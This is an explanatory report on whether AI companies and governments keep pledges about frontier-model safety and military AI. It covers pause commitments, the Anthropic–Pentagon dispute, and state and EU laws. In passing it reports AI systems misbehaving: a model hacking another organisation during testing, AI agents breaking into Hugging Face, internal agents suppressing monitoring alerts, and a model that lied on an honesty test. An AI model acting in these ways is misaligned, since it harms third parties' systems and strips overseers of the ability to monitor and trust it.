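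OpenAI seems to think its own rules are not enough. Six days after it released Astra, it said that AI systems that speed up AI development require "more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's and Meta's pause language

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it would pause further release or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready. The aim was to keep any model from passing a dangerous threshold unprotected. The option of other steps let the company avoid a pause, but the statement clearly covered development as well as release.

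In the February 2025 version, which focused more on release, Google DeepMind promised to make a model generally available only after an internal governance body had accepted the case that it was safe. That wording does not cover "experimental" releases, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's the following month. The company also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

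A later dispute concerned Google's framework, which calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on a well-known reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher recounts that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on that model. When pressed, Google added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If Google did run the tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but outsiders had no results to check during that week.

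Meta was blunter in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if it couldn't reduce the risk. It would let only a small number of experts use the model and would protect it against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta also said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a scenario but did not enable all of it.

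The word "uniquely" weakens this promise considerably, because a model that could guide an attack would not trigger the halt if another company's model could already do the same. Meta has since published a fuller framework that also deals with loss of control over AI systems. In August 2026 Meta disclosed a real case of this danger, in which a model in development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

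All four of the leading American developers had thus made their restraint depend on rivals within about six months.

| Company | Date | What loosens the rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None specified |
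| Meta | February 2025 | Something else already enables the same attack | None specified |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, add no meaningful risk, say so publicly and stay safer than the rival |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the four, and OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September announcements about Astra. Google DeepMind's is the loosest, because the company doesn't specify how many developers must hold back before its promise applies. Under all four clauses, one careless developer could give several careful ones a reason to lower their safeguards.

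### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies' safety practices in its Summer 2026 index. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. OpenAI's pledge is better described as weakened, because its framework still required it to halt at Critical. The reviewers also urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

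Counting weakened pledges misses companies that ignore a rule without changing it. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Unless the rule contained that exception, the release broke it.

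The grades deserve some caution. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute published only averages. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, so the reviewers may not have known about everything the other four had done. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

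Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, was more hopeful about the companies that had answered the survey. "It shows that they care," he said.

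The index also covers only evidence from before OpenAI's pauses. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other well-resourced companies in several countries stopped too, under terms everyone could verify. Neither promised to go first. OpenAI then paused alone in August and again in September, each time to repair its own systems, and restarted without asking its rivals to stop.

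## What became of promises about military AI?

When OpenAI paused its training in 2026, no customer was demanding that it continue. Promises about military AI are harder to keep because armed forces want the technology and can pay well for it or punish a refusal. States have promised very little, while Google, OpenAI and Meta promised more and then withdrew much of it. In February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to give up two limits on military use.

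### The American directive that is not a ban

United States policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, corrects the common belief that the country has promised not to build them. People who believe this usually have in mind Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023.

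The directive classifies weapons by what the human operator does.

| Type of weapon | Common name | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | Selects the targets, which the weapon then attacks |
| Human-supervised | Human on the loop | Watches the weapon and can stop an attack |
| Autonomous | Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets by itself |

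The Pentagon may build all three, but it must design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording had not changed since 2012, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is flexible and can mean different things for different weapons, or even for different functions of one weapon. Judgment also doesn't require control, so a commander who studies an area and decides to send in a weapon that picks its own targets may have exercised enough judgment.

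The directive mainly requires the Pentagon to follow its own procedures. Engineers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

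The rules also have large gaps. They do not cover cyber weapons or mines. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the rules bind only the Defense Department, so they do not apply to the police or to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch (2023) warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over any autonomous weapons that left the country.

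An outsider would struggle to detect a violation, because a drone that uses software to pick its targets can look identical to one that relies on a person. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has autonomous weapons. Congress is better placed to detect violations, because the Pentagon must send it a yearly report on such weapons until 2029 and notify it of waivers and of changes to the directive.

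The directive therefore contains no promise to give up a weapon, and none of the six outcomes applies to it. Officials have said the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. AI companies use the same reasoning in their competitor clauses.

The Pentagon's interest in these weapons is growing. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). None of this conflicts with the directive, but officials who want weapons quickly will have more reason to ask for waivers.

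### Two statements between governments

In November 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to check that military AI complies with international law, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon.

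By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, not including China and Russia. The Congressional Research Service still gave that figure in March 2026 and mentioned no withdrawals, so the declaration probably stands. It is unclear how much it matters to the Trump administration. In a January 2026 memo, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. That instruction is compatible with the declaration, since the declaration calls for little that a lawful and competent military wouldn't do anyway.

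The declaration is best classed as untested, because a breach would be almost impossible to prove. Each government decides for itself whether its testing and training are adequate, and it doesn't have to show anyone the results.

An early draft included a firmer sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out. A year later, on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a similar promise when they met in Lima, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

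This promise is clear but easy to keep. Leaders have little reason to let a machine make such an important decision, and the United States had already stated a similar policy in 2022. The promise may still be useful, because without it each country might fear that the other was automating its arsenal to strike back faster, and feel pressure to do the same.

It is unclear whether the Biden-Xi statement still has American support. Biden left office two months after making it, and a new president can easily drop such a promise, as American landmine policy shows. When Trump and Xi met in November 2026, they reportedly agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, a much vaguer commitment. Xi is still in power, so China's half of the promise has not been tested by a change of leader.

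Nobody outside the two governments could detect a breach, because a missile launched by a computer looks the same on radar as one launched by a president. The promise could also weaken without anyone clearly breaking it. If an AI warning system gave a president five minutes and one recommended response, the president would formally make the decision but might have little real control over it. This promise is also untested, judging by the public evidence.

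### How three companies dropped their limits

Google, OpenAI and Meta had each published a broader restriction than any of these governments accepted. All three loosened it within thirteen months.

| Company and date | Before | After | How the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses and no weapons development | No use of its services to harm people, including by developing or using weapons | A changelog entry about making the policy clearer |
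| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | The same ban, with exceptions for American defence agencies and their contractors | A public announcement |
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | A blog post about updated principles, which did not mention the deleted list |

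In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also let its Maven contract expire. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Google appears to have kept its pledge under pressure, but it also said it lacked certifications needed for parts of the contract, so it may have withdrawn from a competition it would have lost anyway.

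Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In a post that day, two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. They disclosed that the principles had changed but didn't mention that the weapons promise was gone. Journalists discovered this by comparing the old and new texts and reported it the same day.

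OpenAI changed its rule even more quietly on 10 January 2024, and the news site The Intercept noticed two days later. OpenAI then said that it still banned using its tools to hurt people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission. Its example was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect widely used software from hackers. The old wording would arguably have banned that project, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for narrowing its rule, but no good reason to call the removal of a whole category a clarification.

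On 4 November 2024, Meta openly announced that it would exempt users such as American defence contractors from its ban on military use of Llama. It argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if their governments used American open models. The ban had been hard to enforce because anyone can download Llama and run it privately, so Meta can't see what most users do with it. Three days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta replied that this was unauthorised, but it could not undo it. The ban had mostly restrained users who obey licences, including the contractors Meta now exempted.

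### Anthropic refuses to lift two limits

By July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Claude's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that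 existing law had not been written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an enemy might sabotage, and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

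Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, and said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Under the published terms, the Pentagon would not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

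The weapons clause is much weaker than it sounds, because the department policy it refers to, Directive 3000.09, does not require human control of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could also rewrite that policy, whereas Anthropic's limit would have applied whatever the policy was.

OpenAI's partial answer was to run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and have cleared staff involved, which would make it hard to install a model on a drone. In a leaked memo to Anthropic employees, Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just replaced his company, and outsiders can't inspect the filters. But if OpenAI really controls the technical protections, they can prevent some uses that a contract can only prohibit. Anthropic had no such control over the models it supplied to the Pentagon.

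### What Anthropic lost, and what the courts decided

Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, stopped using Claude within days. One business partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute, many of them worried about being associated with the company.

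The larger figures are less certain. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions. But a judge blocked most of the measures on 26 March, so much of the predicted loss may never have happened.

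Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one of the designations, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She also found that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, which undercut the claim that Anthropic might sabotage military operations.

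On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly and honestly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk for which the law allows blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

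Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Claude is still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

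Even a complete victory in court would give Anthropic's limits little protection. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so the government can lawfully drop a company that keeps such a promise. The courts are deciding only what else the government may do.

### How much military work the limits covered

As critics of Anthropic point out, its two limits did not restrict most military uses of AI. The Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. Anthropic has also listed operational planning among the military uses of its models. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

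The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told them the company had no objection to it.

The limit on autonomous weapons may also be temporary. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI is too unreliable to power them. Anthropic could drop the limit without contradicting this position once it thought Claude was reliable enough.

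Anthropic also could not have enforced either limit, because both were terms in a contract and it can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any other frontier model, into an autonomous weapon. If it had done so secretly, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak.

### What a pledge kept at a cost looks like

Despite these weaknesses, this is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a pledge under pressure. The Pentagon made a specific demand with a deadline, and Anthropic knew the likely penalty three days in advance. It could have avoided the penalty by signing a clause similar to the one its main rival accepted, but it refused, and the penalty followed the next day. Much of the evidence also comes from court proceedings, where the government had the motive and opportunity to dispute Anthropic's account.

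An untested pledge doesn't show whether its maker will keep it under pressure. Google's promise not to build weapons lasted more than six years, but for most of that time nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had turned down any work it wanted. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 gave outsiders better evidence of its restraint than they had of Google's.

How much Anthropic's refusal shows about its sincerity depends on whether an insincere company would also have refused. Anthropic had some selfish reasons to refuse, since giving in might have driven away some of the many employees and customers who care about safety. The government's lawyers pointed out that investors valued the company more highly than when the dispute began. Judge Lin replied that the increase reflected her order blocking the government's measures. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that order when it refused,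 so the risk it took is evidence of sincerity even if its losses turn out to be small.

It is also unclear how firm the refusal was. The two sides kept exchanging draft contracts after the designation, and on 4 March a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". They never reached a deal. Anthropic may have been holding to its limits while the Pentagon moved towards them, or it may have been ready to accept softer wording.

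The refusal is also weak evidence about whether the company will keep its other promises. On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic risked losing one large customer and some of that customer's suppliers by keeping the two military limits. A pause could have lost it its place among the leading AI developers, and the company was no longer willing to promise one.

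## Do promises last longer once the law backs them?

California's law on AI safety frameworks had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and the law did not prevent the change. States have broken legal promises too, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. But single cases can mislead, and researchers have studied much larger numbers of promises, both legally binding and nonbinding.

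### Most treaties miss their aims

A treaty is the firmest legal form that states can give a promise. Steven Hoffman led a ten-year search for studies that measured whether treaties achieve their aims. According to his account for Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. The team pooled the results of the 82 better studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

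Enforcement was the only design feature that looked likely to help the other treaties. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise policymakers to use it more. That fits the repeated game described earlier, since a country soon notices a new tariff on its exports and can respond with its own. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because states may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already expect to keep.

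The poor average result for treaties is a weak guide to promises not to build something. A fishing treaty can fail even if everyone obeys it, because its quota may be too high to save the fish, but if everyone obeys a ban on a weapon, nobody has the weapon. The main question for such promises is whether states comply, which Hoffman's team did not set out to measure.

### Chemical companies without penalties

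The closest precedent for AI companies' safety frameworks may be Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association set up in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members said the approach had no force behind it.

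King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

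Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the study is stronger evidence that the programme had no visible benefit than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

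King and Lenox suspected that membership served partly as cover for careless firms, which could share the good name of careful ones. They contrasted it with the nuclear power industry's safety body, which had a government regulator behind it. That body twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to use outside checks and some source of pressure, such as the threat of regulation.

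AI companies also write their own targets and mostly grade themselves, so the warning applies to them. But firms in Responsible Care agreed to improve gradually, whereas a firm that makes a pause commitment agrees to stop. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each is easier to watch. However, King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect only because the law already required factories to report their pollution, and no comparable public record exists for dangerous AI models.

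### Targets that vanished

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined what happened when 1,041 firms' promises to cut their carbon emissions by 2020 fell due. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, a climate disclosure organisation. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or its purchased energy.

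| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the target | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting the target without disclosing the result | 320 | 31% |

Finnair's financial statements, for example, no longer mentioned its 2020 target when that year came, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some of the firms whose targets vanished had set more ambitious ones instead. But among the firms whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate, 63% would have missed the vanished target. In the terms used here for pledges, most of these targets were quietly revised or lapsed.

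Firms faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no significant drop in share prices, environmental ratings or media sentiment. Firms had gained better ratings and coverage when they announced the targets, whether or not they later met them.

The three failures that made the news were all ones the firms had admitted in their own reports. Shares in two of those firms, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did about 6% and 4% worse than expected around the time of the coverage. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that outsiders may punish firms that admit their failures and overlook the others.

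About a third of companies' targets vanished in countries with environmental disclosure laws, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may prefer to drop a target than to miss it publicly. The countries also differ in other ways, so the laws may not be the cause. Dated, numerical targets are also easier to judge than most promises not to build something, which have no due date. Still, the vanished targets suggest a need for a rule that makes companies account for promises they drop.

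### How California turns a framework into a duty

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, contains a rule of that kind (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

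Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised or escaping human control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and the risks from using models internally.

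Once a company has published its rules, the law makes breaking them illegal, but it doesn't say where the company must set its thresholds or when it must stop. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

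A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is "material", which the law doesn't define, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would outlaw some of the quiet revisions described earlier, such as adding an important clause, disclosing it in a footnote and never justifying it. But the notice can come after the change, so a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Critics had more warning when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

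SB 53 also fixes the timing problem in the White House and Seoul commitments. A developer must publish its report on a new frontier model by the time it makes the model available to others. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to stretch that exemption to cover an "experimental" release. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their risks or whether they follow their framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects whistleblowers.

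### New York and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers reportedly agreed to amend it, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. The version lawmakers first passed would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they replaced that text in 2026. The duties in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) now follow California's almost word for word, although a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will also require a developer to file a disclosure statement with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there.

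The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, regardless of their own policies. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office, and record how and why they change it. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

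| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the company must obey | Its own framework | Its own framework | A general duty to reduce systemic risk; the code shows one way to do so |
| Changing the framework | Publish the new text and reasons within 30 days | Publish the new text and reasons within 30 days | Tell the AI Office and keep a log of changes |
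| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The American figures for later violations come from the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), which also rules out private lawsuits under the act. The European penalty is much larger. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, which is comparable to the revenue it might lose by delaying a release. But as of early December 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months, so it has had little time to show how it will use that power.

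### California's first disputes

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's own framework seemed to require. A year earlier, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog could not take the matter to court itself.

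California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The state claims that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety and that its conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim depends on a company having a safety framework. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could far exceed $1 million. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (CyberScoop, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

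OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled.

The deception claim shows that general law can give force to a voluntary promise. If a company tells the public that it takes certain precautions and doesn't, a state may be able to sue it for misleading people. But Bonta's complaint also draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including a report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other companies may decide to promise and disclose less, which would be broadly in line with the emissions study.

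### Do these laws reward vague promises?

The American laws hold a company only to what it writes, so they seem to penalise companies for making precise commitments. xAI, for example, seems to have broken its own limit on how often its models may lie. If a company broke such a limit in its SB 53 framework today, the attorney general would have a simple case against it, but none against a company that had only promised to "consider" honesty.

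A company can also keep its boldest promises out of the document the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it removed the pause commitment from the policy. There is no evidence that SB 53 caused the removal, and Anthropic gave other reasons, but keeping the documents separate probably reduced the legal risk of its voluntary promises.

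Still, the fines are too small to explain much of the vagueness in companies' rules. If a precise rule carries a 10% chance of an accidental violation, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue of $500 million. Fines this small also can't make a company keep a promise that has become very expensive. Bad publicity and larger lawsuits are better reasons to word promises cautiously and to keep them.

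The law also limits how vague a company can be. A framework must cover all ten topics to comply, and a company can't lawfully claim to follow strict rules while ignoring them. These requirements guarantee that a promise exists and that the public can read it, but the promise may still require little of the company. Downs and colleagues made the same criticism of treaties.

Fixing that would require someone other than the company to set a minimum. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require a state office to write minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' frameworks keep such risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield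 (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act because the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents largely from the companies. Their argument is reasonable, although Freedman runs an organisation that promotes this kind of oversight.

### When the law discourages restraint

Some laws discourage companies from joint restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

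American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, which could include an agreement to build better models more slowly. The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed. Courts usually require more than parallel conduct, since several executives can say similar things in public without having made a deal. But if there was an agreement, a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could forbid competitive bidding because cheap work endangered the public.

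Antitrust law complicates the kind of pause that companies now say they would accept. A company that stops alone runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. But Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a pause only if other leading developers stop too, and negotiating one could look like the cooperation that antitrust law forbids. An industry body would have similar trouble punishing a company that didn't comply. King and Lenox cited antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

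Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which conversations are allowed, but private parties could still sue.

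### Amodei's proposal

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute don't need to agree with one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

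This would go much further than SB 53, because a company could not escape the duty by rewriting its own framework. The wait would be several times longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in August. The duty would also apply to rivals, which addresses the objection Anthropic gave when it dropped its own pause commitment nine months earlier.

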